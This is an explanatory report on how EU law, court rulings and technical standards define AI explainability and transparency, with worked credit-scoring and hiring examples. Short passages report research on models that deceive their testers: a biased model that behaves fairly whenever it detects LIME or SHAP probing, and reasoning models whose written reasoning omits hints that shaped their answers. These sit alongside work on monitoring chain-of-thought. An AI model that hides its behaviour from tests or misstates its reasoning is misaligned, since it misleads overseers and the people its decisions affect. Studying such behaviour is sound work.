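Evidence of how well the definition handles simpler software should come after the high-risk rules for credit scoring begin in December 2027. The definition will have failed if a hand-built scorecard counts as an AI system in one member state and ordinary software in another, if its classification is hard to predict, or if banks abandon useful automation to stay outside the Act. The German Banking Industry Committee already reports that some national supervisors have had difficulty interpreting the definition.

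Supporters of general wording expect courts to settle doubtful cases, so a Court of Justice ruling on regression would not by itself show that the wording had failed. It would count against the wording if the Court then had to rule separately on decision trees, expert systems and every other familiar method.

The European Commission expects the vast majority of AI systems to face no requirements under the Act, so finding that the definition covers trivial software would prove little.

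## Explainability and transparency in European law

The small share of AI systems covered by the AI Act's strictest rules must be "transparent", and the people they affect can sometimes demand an "explanation". The Act defines neither word. Both are matters of judgment, and researchers have changed their minds more than once about which models and methods qualify. A company must therefore work out what the law requires and then whether any current technique can meet that requirement.

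### From "explicability" to the AI Act

The terms "explainability" and "transparency" came into EU policy from ethics. In 2018 a group of scholars led by the philosopher Luciano Floridi proposed five principles for AI. They took four from medical ethics and added "explicability", which covered both how a system works and who is responsible for the way it works. The European Commission's High-Level Expert Group on AI, which included Floridi, adopted the word in its *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* in April 2019.

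The guidelines used three similar words for different things. Explicability was an ethical principle, which the group linked to fairness because people can't contest a decision without knowing how it was made. Transparency was one of seven practical requirements and had three parts: explainability, traceability (records of data and processes), and communication, which included telling people they were dealing with AI. The group accepted that some models can't be fully explained, and for those it suggested audits, records and openness about what the system can do.

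Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022), in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, traced the terms "explainability" and "transparency" through European Commission documents. The Commission's 2020 white paper mentioned explainability only to say that symbolic reasoning might help make neural networks more explainable. The Commission's 2021 draft of the AI Act required high-risk systems to be transparent enough for users to interpret their output. Bordt and colleagues couldn't tell whether explainability was a separate duty or just one way of being transparent, and they asked legislators to clarify this.

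Legislators dropped the expert group's term "explicability" and used "explainability" in recital 27 of the AI Act, which recalls the group's principles. According to the recital, transparency means developing and using AI in a way that allows appropriate traceability and explainability, while making people aware that they are interacting with AI, informing deployers of a system's capabilities and limitations, and informing affected people of their rights. This list closely follows the expert group's. The binding duties are in separate articles, each with a different audience.

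### Who has to tell whom

Article 13 requires a high-risk system to be "sufficiently transparent to enable deployers to interpret a system's output" and use it appropriately (Future of Life Institute, *Article 13*). Deployers are the organisations that use a system. A bank that buys credit-scoring software is a deployer, but a person applying for a loan is not, so Article 13 gives the applicant nothing directly. The provider must supply instructions that cover matters such as accuracy, known risks and, "where applicable", the system's ability to provide information relevant to explaining its output. The phrase "where applicable" suggests that a system without that ability can still comply. Bordt and colleagues read the 2021 draft as asking for less than computer scientists usually mean by an explanation, and the final text supports their reading.

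Article 50's duties are mostly meant to inform the public. The European Commission summarises them as telling people when they interact directly with an AI system, marking AI-generated content in a machine-readable way, and disclosing deepfakes, emotion recognition and some AI-written texts on matters of public interest. A chatbot's provider can meet the first duty with a one-line notice at the top of the window, even if nobody knows why the chatbot answers as it does.

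Article 53 of the AI Act requires providers of general-purpose AI models to keep technical documentation for the authorities, give companies that build on the model enough information to understand its capabilities and limits, and publish a summary of the training content. Annex XII calls the material for other companies "transparency information", although it describes the model as a whole and does not explain individual outputs.

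According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, the July 2026 amendment delayed most of the high-risk rules and left much of the remaining timetable unchanged. The table includes two rights to an explanation, one in the AI Act and one in the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data.

| Provision | Who informs whom | About what | Applies from |
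|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 13 | Providers inform deployers | How to interpret and use a high-risk system's output | 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III, such as credit scoring; 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products |
| AI Act, Article 50 | Providers and deployers inform the public | That they are dealing with AI or its output | 2 August 2026; 2 December 2026 for marking content from systems already on the market |
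| AI Act, Article 53 | Model providers inform authorities, other companies and the public | A model's capabilities, limits and training | 2 August 2025; 2 August 2027 for models already on the market |
| AI Act, Article 86 | Deployers inform the person affected | The AI system's role in a decision, and the decision's main elements | 2 August 2026 on paper, probably 2 December 2027 in effect |
| GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | Whoever controls the data informs the person affected | The logic of an automated decision | 25 May 2018 |

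A company could therefore truthfully say it complies with the AI Act's transparency rules and mean only that its chatbot identifies itself as an AI. A customer who understood "transparency" in the research sense would expect much more.

### The right to an explanation in Article 86

Article 86 is the only provision of the AI Act that entitles individuals to an explanation of a particular decision. According to the text on the European Commission's *Article 86* page, the deployer must have based the decision on output from a high-risk system listed in Annex III, other than one for critical infrastructure. The decision must have legal effects or affect the person to a similar degree, and the person must consider the effect harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. They can then obtain "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the decision-making procedure and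 of the main elements of the decision.

It is unclear whether anyone can use the Article 86 right yet. The amendment, reproduced in Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), postponed three sections of the Act's Chapter III. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, and the amendment doesn't mention it, so formally it has applied since 2 August 2026. But the right depends on a system being high-risk, and the rule that classifies Annex III systems as high-risk is among those postponed to December 2027.

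An applicant's lawyer could argue that Article 86 refers directly to Annex III and doesn't need the classification rule. The exemption in Article 111(2) for systems already in use makes this argument difficult. A system loses this exemption only if its design changes significantly once the Chapter III rules apply. No system can meet that condition before then, so the Article 86 right probably has no effect until December 2027.

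Because of the same provision, a private bank that keeps its scoring system unchanged after 2027 may never owe its applicants an explanation under Article 86. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if they are unchanged.

Article 86 also applies only where EU law doesn't already provide the same right. The GDPR already provides it for most automated credit decisions, and the EU's new Consumer Credit Directive, which was due to apply from 20 November 2026, gives borrowers a further right to an explanation of an automated credit assessment. An article from AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme on algorithms in society, argues that Article 86 may have limited effect because of the GDPR. Article 86 mainly adds a right to an explanation of decisions that a person takes with help from AI, since the GDPR right mostly concerns decisions based solely on automated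 processing. The Court of Justice narrowed this gap in *SCHUFA Holding* (2023), when it held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it.

### A phone contract for €10 a month

Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions about them. For years lawyers disagreed about whether this amounted to a right to an explanation. The word "explanation" appears only in a recital. In 2022 Bordt and colleagues wrote that the question would ultimately need a ruling, and the Court of Justice of the European Union gave one in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025).

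An Austrian mobile phone operator refused a customer, identified in the judgment as CK, a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet found her not creditworthy enough. The Austrian data protection authority ordered the agency to explain the logic of the assessment, but the agency replied that anything beyond what it had already told her was a trade secret.

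The information the agency had given her was not much help. It said it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting", and it sent her a score that suggested her credit standing was very good. In October 2019 an Austrian federal court ruled that this didn't meet the GDPR's requirements. The City of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the ruling, then decided that the agency had done enough, although the agency had sent her nothing further.

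CK challenged that decision in a Vienna court, which asked an expert what the agency should disclose. The expert said it should disclose the personal data used, the mathematical formula, the value CK had received for each factor, and the intervals within which different data received the same value. The expert also wanted the agency to list the scores it had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after CK's, so that CK could check the agency's answer. The Vienna court asked the Court of Justice whether the GDPR required all this.

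The Court of Justice of the European Union first compared the word "meaningful" across language versions. The Dutch and Portuguese versions emphasise usefulness, the Romanian relevance, and the Spanish and Polish importance, while the English and German words can mean either intelligibility or value. The judges treated these senses as complementary, so the information has to satisfy all of them. They read "logic" just as broadly, noting that the Czech text refers to a procedure and the Polish to principles. They did not consult computer scientists' usage of either word.

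The judges then considered the purpose of the right. The GDPR lets people express their view of an automated decision and contest it, which they can't do properly without understanding the reasons for it. The judges concluded that people have a genuine right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to their data, in a concise and intelligible form.

Neither a bare formula nor a detailed description of every step is concise and intelligible enough to pass this test. The formula's failure is what one would expect from Gyevnar and colleagues' view of transparency. The explanation must let people understand which of their personal data the company used, and a company can't avoid the duty by pointing out that its system is complicated. The judges suggested that the Vienna court could find it sufficient to tell CK how far a change in her data would have led to a different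 result.

The judgment partly addresses the expert's concern about checking. If a company believes an explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's data, it must give the information to the authority or court, which decides how much the person may see. Austria's general rule against access to trade secrets was therefore incompatible with the GDPR. The agency also had to explain why the score it sent CK differed from the assessment that had led to the refusal.

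BEUC's *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a position paper from a European federation of consumer organisations, argues convincingly that the same standard should govern Article 86, because both texts use the word "meaningful" and because the judges derived the scope of the right from its purpose, a method that works equally well for the AI Act. BEUC also wants explanations to help people discover infringements of the Act, such as biased training data or a lack of human oversight. That would be useful to consumers, but Article 86 offers less support for it, since it covers only the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The bank may not even know how the software company chose its data.

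### What researchers have meant by "explainable"

Computer scientists were arguing about these words before the expert group met. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, first circulated in 2016, Zachary Lipton complained that researchers called models interpretable without saying what they meant. He distinguished transparency from post hoc explanation. A model is transparent if a person can follow the model itself, for example by working through the whole calculation or making sense of each part. In post hoc explanation, a separate method produces an account of the output after training. Lipton noted that simple types of model aren't always transparent, since nobody can follow a linear formula with thousands of inputs. He also warned that a post hoc explanation could be plausible but misleading.

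Post hoc methods nevertheless became very popular, because they work with almost any model. In 2017 Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee introduced one of the best known, SHAP, which adapts a method from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its members. For a credit score it works as follows:

1. Calculate the average score of a reference set of people. This is the baseline.
2. Reveal the applicant's facts to the model one at a time, and record how much each one changes the score. Values from the reference set stand in for facts not yet revealed.
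3. Repeat this for every possible order of revealing the facts, and average the changes for each fact.

With three facts there are six orders. With many facts the software has to use shortcuts or estimates. The averages always add up to the difference between the applicant's score and the baseline:

score = baseline + φ₁ + φ₂ + … + φₙ

Each φ is the contribution, or attribution, of one fact. LIME, a slightly older method, makes small changes to the applicant's data and fits a simple model to the results. Counterfactual methods search for changes that would reverse the decision, such as an extra €10,000 of income.

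Cynthia Rudin argued against explaining complex models after the fact in a 2019 article, *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*. If an explanation matched a complex model perfectly, she argued, it would be as complex as the model, so any simpler explanation must be wrong in some cases. She recommended models that people can follow directly. In one of her examples, a few rules about age, sex and past offences predicted rearrest about as accurately as COMPAS, a proprietary tool that American courts used.

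Rudin called such models "interpretable" and used "explainable" for black boxes with a post hoc explanation attached, so in her usage, calling a model explainable is close to a criticism. Recital 27 of the Act treats explainability as desirable. An engineer who learned the term from her article and a lawyer who learned it from the Act could therefore agree that a system is explainable but disagree about whether to buy it.

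### Explaining one refusal

Suppose a bank scores loan applicants from 0 to 1 and lends to those who score at least 0.40. It refuses one applicant and sends her this SHAP attribution:

| Item | Contribution |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.50 |
| Income | −0.12 |
| Debt | −0.20 |
| Account age | +0.05 |
| Score | 0.23 |

The applicant learns that her debt lowered her score most, that her income lowered it too, and that the age of her account helped slightly. These effects are relative to the average person in the reference set, whom the bank hasn't described. She doesn't learn what score she needed, which debts the bank counted, or what would have changed the result.

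The table alone would probably not satisfy *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. The bank would have to explain, in language she could follow, which of her personal data it had used and how it had used them to reach a refusal. She could separately ask for a copy of the data and find, for example, that the bank had counted a loan she had already repaid. If Article 86 applied, the bank would also have to describe the score's role, such as whether an employee could have overruled it, and any other main elements of the decision.

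Telling her how different facts would have affected the decision, as the judges suggested, would help her more. If the bank's formula simply adds points for each fact, the bank can calculate this from the table. With average debt, she would have scored 0.43 and received the loan, but with average income she would have scored only 0.35 and the bank would still have refused. In a more complicated model, the effect of debt might depend on income, so the table would not be enough and the bank would have to run the model again with the changed facts.

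The attribution also depends on the reference set. Suppose the formula adds 0.12 for each €1,000 of monthly income and the applicant earns €1,000 less than the average in the reference set, which gives the −0.12. If the bank instead compares her with its existing borrowers, who earn on average €1,500 a month more than the first group but otherwise resemble it, the baseline rises by 0.18 to 0.68 and the contribution of income becomes −0.30. Her score is still 0.23, but income has replaced debt as the main reason for the refusal.

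Neither table contains an arithmetical error. If the bank suspected its debt records were unreliable, it would have a reason to send the second table.

### Choosing among explanations

Bordt and colleagues base their argument on this kind of discretion. They distinguish cooperative settings, such as a developer looking for a fault in a model, from adversarial ones, where the person giving the explanation and the person receiving it want different things. For example, a bank that has refused a loan wants an explanation that nobody can successfully challenge, and if several are defensible, it can choose the one that suits it.

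To find out how much choice there is, they trained ordinary models on public datasets and applied common explanation methods, with standard settings where these existed:

- **Different methods.** They trained a model on US census records to predict who earned more than $50,000 a year, and it was right 87% of the time. Four methods then explained the same prediction for the same person. One version of SHAP gave considerable weight to the person's age, while the counterfactual method DiCE gave the most weight to capital gains.
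- **Many counterfactuals.** In a German credit dataset with 20 facts about each person, they found more than 100 different counterfactual explanations for every individual.
- **Different models.** Two models of diabetes agreed on 94% of their predictions, but SHAP could explain the same prediction differently for each. In the credit data, fewer than half of the counterfactuals that worked for one model and a typical applicant also worked for a second model.
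- **Untrained models.** A breast cancer model was right 96% of the time. They trained another on random labels, and it was right only 36% of the time. The SHAP explanations of the two were hard to tell apart.
- **Different reference sets.** In an artificial example with two groups of people, changing the reference set moved almost the entire attribution from one fact to another.

The experiments show what a bank could do, but they aren't evidence that any bank has done it. Most of the comparisons are charts for individual people, with no overall rate of disagreement, though the appendix charts cover the first people in each test set rather than a favourable selection. A defender of SHAP could also object that the methods should give different results because they answer different questions. Bordt and colleagues reply that this is their point, because the law doesn't specify which question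 the bank has to answer.

Their accuracy figures also give Rudin some support. On the credit data, logistic regression was right 74% of the time and the more complex model 76%. On the diabetes data, the figures were 71% and 74%. A bank may care a great deal about two percentage points, but the loss is small if the law really requires a model that people can follow. Bordt and colleagues expected interpretable models to be harder to manipulate, but knew of no research that had tested them in an adversarial setting.

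Other researchers have strengthened the criticism. In 2020 Dylan Slack and colleagues had already built a racist model that gave unbiased results whenever it detected that LIME or SHAP was testing it, so the explanations pointed to irrelevant facts. Satyapriya Krishna and colleagues found in 2022 that data scientists often got conflicting explanations and had no principled way to choose between them. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2024), Blair Bilodeau and colleagues proved that for reasonably rich types of model, SHAP and similar methods can do no better than guessing at some questions about a model's behaviour, such as whether a small increase in income would raise the score. Xuanxiang Huang and Joao Marques-Silva constructed cases where SHAP's underlying method gave more weight to irrelevant facts than to relevant ones.

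Engineers still use SHAP despite these criticisms, and Bordt and colleagues don't object when everyone involved wants the same thing. Researchers mainly distrust such explanations as evidence when the party supplying them has something to hide. Unfortunately, that is the case in most situations where a person would use a legal right to an explanation.

### Models that describe their own reasoning

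Since ChatGPT appeared, much research on explanation has moved to language models, which lawmakers hardly had in mind in 2019. Ranking the influence of each word in a long prompt does little to explain why a model wrote a particular answer. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability instead try to work out the calculations inside the network. They look for patterns of internal activity that correspond to concepts, then alter those patterns to see whether the output changes as expected.

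In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Anthropic researchers traced how one of the company's models added 36 and 59. One part of the network estimated the total while another worked out the last digit. When asked how it had found the answer, the model described the method children learn at school, carrying the one. The researchers reported that their technique gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. In the same month, a Google DeepMind team gave lower priority to a popular interpretability technique after simpler methods did better at detecting harmful requests.

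Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer, which looks like the explanation that the law requires. Anthropic's *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) tested whether this written reasoning included what had determined the answer. The researchers gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a note suggesting an answer. When the models switched to the hinted answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning 25% of the time and DeepSeek's R1 did so 39% of the time.

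Those models are now old, and the figures may not hold for newer ones. In December 2025, OpenAI researchers reported more encouraging results in *Monitoring Monitorability*. Most of the leading reasoning models they tested were fairly easy to monitor through their written reasoning, though not perfectly, and longer reasoning generally made monitoring easier. But written reasoning can help an overseer catch misbehaviour without fully explaining why a model reached a decision, and a refused applicant needs something closer to a full explanation.

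A bank that used a language model to assess applications could send each applicant the model's stated reasons. These reasons would be concise, fluent and easy to understand, so they would meet the Court's requirements about form better than any formula, but they might not describe the procedure "actually applied".

### Whether an approximate explanation is enough

Whether a company can meet a legal duty to explain with methods that researchers no longer trust for this purpose depends largely on how strictly courts read "actually applied". On a strict reading, an approximation that is wrong for some applicants doesn't explain the decisions about them, so a lender would need an interpretable model or a much better explanation method. On a looser reading, a fair summary of the main factors is enough.

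Some legal scholars cited by Bordt and colleagues think that data protection law requires a company to justify its decision more than to describe the mechanism behind it. This looser reading has some merit. People also give inaccurate accounts of how they made decisions, and courts have long accepted a loan officer's written reasons without asking how the officer actually reached the decision. But a justification helps an applicant only if it rests on true statements about her data and the bank's criteria. In CK's case, the agency's account didn't fit the refusal, and the judges required the agency to explain the difference.

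The judges' suggestion avoids some of the technical problems. If the bank says that lower debt would have changed the decision, anyone with access to its model can check by running it again with lower debt. Bilodeau and colleagues similarly found that repeatedly querying a model about a specific question can work better than elaborate attribution methods. The bank could still choose which true statements to give. If more than 100 changes would each have led to approval, it could tell the applicant to earn more without mentioning the debt it had recorded wrongly.

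A ruling from the Court of Justice could settle the legal part of the question. The most useful case would be one in which a company had sent an attribution chart and an expert showed that another standard method gave a different main reason. The Court would have to decide whether the chart described the procedure actually applied, and whether the company alone could choose the method. Until then, national courts could reach different answers, since *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* leaves them to judge whether a particular explanation is good enough.

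The practical part needs an experiment. A regulator could take a sample of explanations, change applicants' data as each explanation describes, and count how often the decision changes as expected. It could then plant a known fault in a test system, such as a penalty for living in a certain postcode, and see whether applicants and their advisers found it from the explanations. If the explanations passed the first test but hardly anyone found the fault, they would be accurate but would not help people contest decisions.

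Bordt and colleagues would say that a regulator with this much access should ignore the explanations and test the model directly for discrimination. They are probably right about discrimination, because it shows up across many decisions. But such a test would not have told CK why she was refused a phone contract, which the GDPR entitles her to know.

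## Explainability and transparency in technical standards

Engineers need to know whether an explanation will be sufficient while they are still building the system, but courts judge it only after somebody has complained. Engineers are therefore more likely to look for an answer in a technical standard than in a judgment. Standards committees could translate between law and research, because they bring engineers, companies and public officials together to agree on wording. But they also write their own definitions, so engineers may have to learn a third vocabulary in addition to those of law and research.

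### Several meanings for the same words

NIST alone has explained these terms in several ways. Phillips, Hahn and colleagues (2021), in *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, set out the agency's principles for AI systems that are meant or required to be explainable:

- **Explanation:** the system supplies evidence or reasons for its outputs, its processes or both.
- **Meaningful:** the intended audience can understand the explanation.
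- **Explanation accuracy:** the explanation correctly reflects the reason for the output or the way the system works.
- **Knowledge limits:** the system operates only under the conditions it was designed for, and only when it is confident enough in its output.

The explanation principle sets no standard of quality, so a false or baffling statement would satisfy it. The principles of meaningfulness and explanation accuracy set that standard. Phillips and colleagues also distinguish explanation accuracy from decision accuracy, since a program can be right to refuse a loan and still give a false reason.

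NIST's explanation principle became weaker during drafting. According to Nextgov's *NIST Releases Core Principles to Judge ‘Explainable AI’* (2020), the draft called for evidence or reasons for all of a system's outputs. The wording in the final text is "outputs and/or processes", so a developer can satisfy the principle by describing how a system works in general, without giving reasons for any particular result.

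A month after the final text, NIST's *Draft taxonomy AI risk* (2021) used "explainability" to mean whether people can easily understand how a model operates, and "interpretability" to mean whether they can use its output to make a meaningful decision. "Transparency" meant that the output was sufficient to evaluate compliance. NIST's *AI RMF 1.0*, the AI Risk Management Framework of January 2023, changed all three definitions. Transparency now concerns what happened in a system, explainability concerns how the system made a decision, and interpretability concerns why it made the decision and what that means to the user. NIST had therefore described explainability in three ways in 16 months, although one of the documents was only a draft.

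The main international texts come from ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), which run a joint committee on AI. Their vocabulary standard, ISO/IEC 22989, dates from 2022. In 2025 they added a technical specification on explainability, ISO/IEC TS 6254, and a standard on transparency, ISO/IEC 12792. The engineering association IEEE has its own transparency standard for autonomous systems, IEEE 7001.

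| Text | Term | Meaning or approach |
|---|---|---|
| Phillips and colleagues (2021) | Explanation | Evidence, support or reasoning related to a system's output or process |
| NIST framework (2023) | Transparency | How far information about a system and its outputs is available to the people interacting with it |
| | Explainability | A representation of the mechanisms underlying the system's operation |
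| | Interpretability | The meaning of the output in the context of the system's designed purpose |
| ISO/IEC 22989 (2022) | Explainability | The ability to express the important factors behind a result in a way people can understand |
| | Transparency | Making appropriate information about a system available to the relevant stakeholders |
| ISO/IEC TS 6254 (2025) | Explainability and interpretability | Methods for meeting different stakeholders' needs during a system's life |
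| ISO/IEC 12792 (2025) | Transparency | A classification of the information that different stakeholders may need |
| IEEE 7001 (2021) | Transparency | Honest, relevant and understandable information about the causes of a system's behaviour, graded from 0 to 5 |

Some of these differences are only in emphasis, but others are contradictions. A note in ISO/IEC 22989 says that explainability is meant to answer the question "Why?", but NIST's framework assigns that question to interpretability. Most standards' definitions of "AI system" derive from the OECD's work, as Sun and colleagues found, but definitions of "explainability" seem to have no common source.

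### One hiring filter under each text

Suppose a software company sells a hospital a filter that scores job applications from 0 to 100 and rejects any below 60. The filter gives a nurse's application a 41.

If the company followed the four principles, it could tell the nurse truthfully and in plain language that the filter had found no current licence in her application. The words "and/or" would also allow it to describe only the general scoring procedure. The principle of knowledge limits would require the filter to decline to score her, rather than explain her score, if it had learned only from applications by nurses trained in one country and she had trained elsewhere.

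Under NIST's framework, the company would have to give her three separate answers: that software had scored her application and rejected it (transparency), that the software compares applicants with people the hospital has hired before (explainability), and that she scored 41 because it found no licence (interpretability). The nurse presumably cares most about the last answer, which counts as interpretability under NIST's framework but as an explanation under the AI Act. In Rudin's usage, the filter would be interpretable only if somebody could follow the scoring itself. A company could therefore advertise an "interpretable" filter that prints a sentence with each score, and sell it to a hospital that expected to inspect the rules.

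ISO/IEC 22989 is a vocabulary and imposes no duties by itself. A company that promised "explainability" as the standard defines it would have to name the important factors behind the 41. A SHAP chart appears to list them, but the definition doesn't specify how to establish which factors were important, so it doesn't settle the researchers' dispute about such methods. ISO/IEC TS 6254 is more practical. Using it, the company would first work out what the nurse, the recruiter and an auditor each need to know, and then choose a method for each. It could use ISO/IEC 12792 to check which facts about the filter to document and for whom.

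Under IEEE 7001, a company chooses or assesses a level of transparency separately for each group of people. For users, level 1 requires little more than a good manual. At level 3, a user can ask the system to explain what it has just done, and at level 4, what it would do in some other situation. Level 4 resembles the explanation that the Court of Justice suggested in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. A hospital could specify a level in its purchasing contract, and that requirement would be much easier to check than a promise of "transparency".

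But the nurse doesn't operate the filter, so the company might treat the recruiter as the user and the nurse as a member of the wider public, for whom IEEE 7001 has a separate scale. She would then be in much the same position as under Article 13 of the AI Act.

### How a European standard gains legal force

Companies may ignore any of these texts unless a law or contract refers to them, as Texas's AI law does with NIST's framework. The EU has a more formal procedure, which it has used since 1985 for products such as toys and machinery. Legislators write the essential requirements into the law and leave the technical details to standards. The European Commission described the procedure to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, in February 2026:

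1. The Commission sends the standards bodies a request. It issued one for AI in 2023 and an amended version in 2025, to match the final AI Act.
2. The standards bodies draft the text. For AI, the European organisations CEN and CENELEC do this in a joint committee, JTC 21, which they set up in June 2021.
3. The Commission assesses whether the finished standard meets the requirements of the law and of its request.
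4. If it does, the Commission cites the standard in the EU's Official Journal.

Only the citation creates a presumption of conformity. If the company selling the hiring filter follows a cited standard, authorities must presume that the filter meets the legal requirements the standard covers, though they can still try to prove otherwise. The company can also comply in some other way, but it must then show for itself that the filter meets those requirements. Few companies will want to do that, so most are likely to follow the cited standard. Member states and the European Parliament can object to a standard after it is cited, and the Commission can then restrict or withdraw the reference.

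During the drafting stage, national standards bodies send the text out for public enquiry. According to Smith in *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*, they have 12 weeks to vote and comment. Seven Commission officials follow JTC 21's work as observers and advise on the law, but they don't vote or write the standards.

The 2025 request covers the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems in Articles 10 to 15, 17 and 43, so it includes Article 13 but not the right to an explanation in Article 86. A cited standard could help settle what the software company must tell the hospital, but not what the hospital must tell the nurse, and a hospital that relied on it for that purpose would have no presumption in its favour.

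European bodies can also adopt an international standard without giving it any legal effect under the Act. They plan to do this with ISO/IEC 42001, on managing AI within an organisation. The European Trade Union Confederation's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) explains that 42001 doesn't cover everything the Act requires of quality management, so JTC 21 wrote a separate standard. A company therefore can't tell from the label "European standard" whether following the text earns the presumption of conformity.

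### The transparency standard in late 2026

JTC 21 originally covered transparency, logging and human oversight in one document, prEN 18229-1 ("pr" marks a draft). At the end of 2025, the committee planned to send it to public enquiry on 23 January 2026. ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026) reported in February that the working group had instead submitted it to the Commission for a check before the enquiry.

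The document then split. In March, Serbia's standards institute (ISS) registered a Part 3 on transparency and human oversight (*prSRPS EN 18229-3*, 2026). CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), the Part 1 that went to enquiry in May, covered only logging. By July transparency had become Part 2, which had been the number for accuracy and robustness five months earlier, so citations of "prEN 18229-2" now need a date to show which document they mean.

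Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg's standards authorities, listed the transparency part of the AI trustworthiness framework as still under development in July. No final version seems to have appeared by early December. DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) shows that the human oversight part was open for comments in Germany until 7 October. According to StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework*, the transparency draft will provide "terminology, concepts, requirements, and guidance", so European engineers should expect another set of definitions, which would carry legal weight if the Commission cited it.

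CEN-CENELEC's *The state of play on European standards supporting the AI Act* describes the AI standards, originally due in April 2025, as "long-overdue". Commission officials told JTC 21 in November 2025 that the main cause of the delay was a shortage of technical expertise. Agreement also takes time, and the draft on risk management alone drew more than 400 requests to reconsider how the editors had dealt with earlier comments. The Commission found that the cybersecurity draft did not yet qualify for citation, and the drafters had to rewrite it extensively.

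JTC 21's drafts use some terms inconsistently, which makes it harder for the committee to reconcile the law's vocabulary with that of research. The committee set up a "technical coherence forum" to look for conflicts between its working groups, and one of the forum's tasks is to agree on common terms.

CEN and CENELEC have tried to speed up. ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) reports that in September 2025 their technical board stopped registering new AI projects unrelated to the Commission's request. The quality management standard suggests that a late draft can still be finished quickly. Its enquiry began on 30 October 2025 and ended with 1,288 comments and a failed vote, but Luxembourg's data sheet listed it as published the following July. At that pace, a transparency draft that entered enquiry by the end of 2026 could be finished before the high-risk rules for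 hiring software apply in December 2027. The Commission would still have to assess and cite it, and companies would have little time to redesign their systems.

### How standards are revised

ISO reviews its international standards at least every five years, and technical specifications such as TS 6254 after three. Members vote to confirm, revise or withdraw the text. A committee can also amend a standard between reviews, as happened after the release of ChatGPT.

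ISO and IEC published their AI vocabulary in July 2022, four months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and later had to amend it to cover generative AI. In December 2025, more than three years after ChatGPT's release, ETUC reported that members had approved the amendment "with comments", meaning the committee still had objections or suggestions to resolve. Luxembourg's July 2026 data sheet still listed only the 2022 edition.

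NIST responded faster than ISO and IEC, publishing a generative AI profile as a companion to its risk framework in July 2024. NIST consults widely but can publish on its own authority, whereas ISO and IEC need the agreement of national bodies. The profile did not change the framework's definitions of transparency, explainability or interpretability.

A new standard takes longer. Voting on the draft of ISO/IEC 12792 began on 23 April 2024, according to the cover of ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Transparency taxonomy of AI systems* (2024). The standard came out in 2025, so even the last stages took many months. The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* (2026) reports that in October 2026 the European Commission proposed to cut the average time for making a European standard from six years to four. A standard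 started on the day ChatGPT came out would be ready in November 2028 at the six-year average, or in November 2026 at the proposed speed.

How quickly a definition becomes outdated depends on its wording. ISO/IEC 22989's definition of transparency, as appropriate information for the relevant people, could last for decades because it specifies so little. Its definition of explainability may date sooner, because it suits a credit score, which has identifiable factors that a bank can list, much better than a language model's answer. Standards that describe particular methods will probably become outdated even faster, so the shorter review period suits them.

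The October proposal would also clarify when the Commission may adopt its own technical rules, called "common specifications", if a standard isn't ready. These would be quicker and would come from a public institution, but they would lack some of the practical knowledge that engineers bring to a committee, which the Commission has already complained is scarce.

### Private committees and public rights

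A standard on transparency is more likely to affect fundamental rights than one on the strength of a bolt. It may determine, for example, whether a hospital can discover that its filter marks down nurses who trained abroad. Critics object to private bodies making such choices. Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that monitors lobbying, complained to the European Ombudsman in 2025 that a few large companies dominated the work on AI standards. The group wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations and the committee's minutes, and to make consultants disclose their clients.

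The complaint relied on two rulings. In *James Elliott Construction* (2016), the Court of Justice held that harmonised standards are part of EU law. Judges can therefore interpret them, and may one day have to decide what "transparency" means in JTC 21's text as well as in the Act. In *Public.Resource.Org*, two non-profits asked the Commission for copies of four harmonised standards, mostly on toy safety. The Commission refused, to protect the standards bodies' commercial interests. On 5 March 2024 the Court ruled that an overriding public interest justified disclosure, because people need to be able to read rules that have legal effects on them.

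The ruling concerned finished standards. European Ombudsman Teresa Anjinho pointed out in an April 2026 letter to the Commission, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, that the Court had taken no position on agendas, minutes or lists of participants. The Commission had told Corporate Europe Observatory that it didn't hold documents showing the experts' affiliations. Draft standards are available during a public enquiry, but Germany's standards institute charges at least €105.20 for the one on human oversight.

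The standard-makers reply that outsiders can take part. About 200 people from 22 European countries registered for JTC 21's meeting in November 2025, including representatives of consumers, trade unions, small firms and equality bodies. Smith counts 17 partner and liaison organisations that may comment on drafts, and anybody in a member country can comment during an enquiry. The committee has also surveyed its participants about inclusiveness, and 146 of the 195 eligible people responded. The European Commission adds that standardisation is a private activity based on consensus, and that public control comes from the Commission's own monitoring and final assessment.

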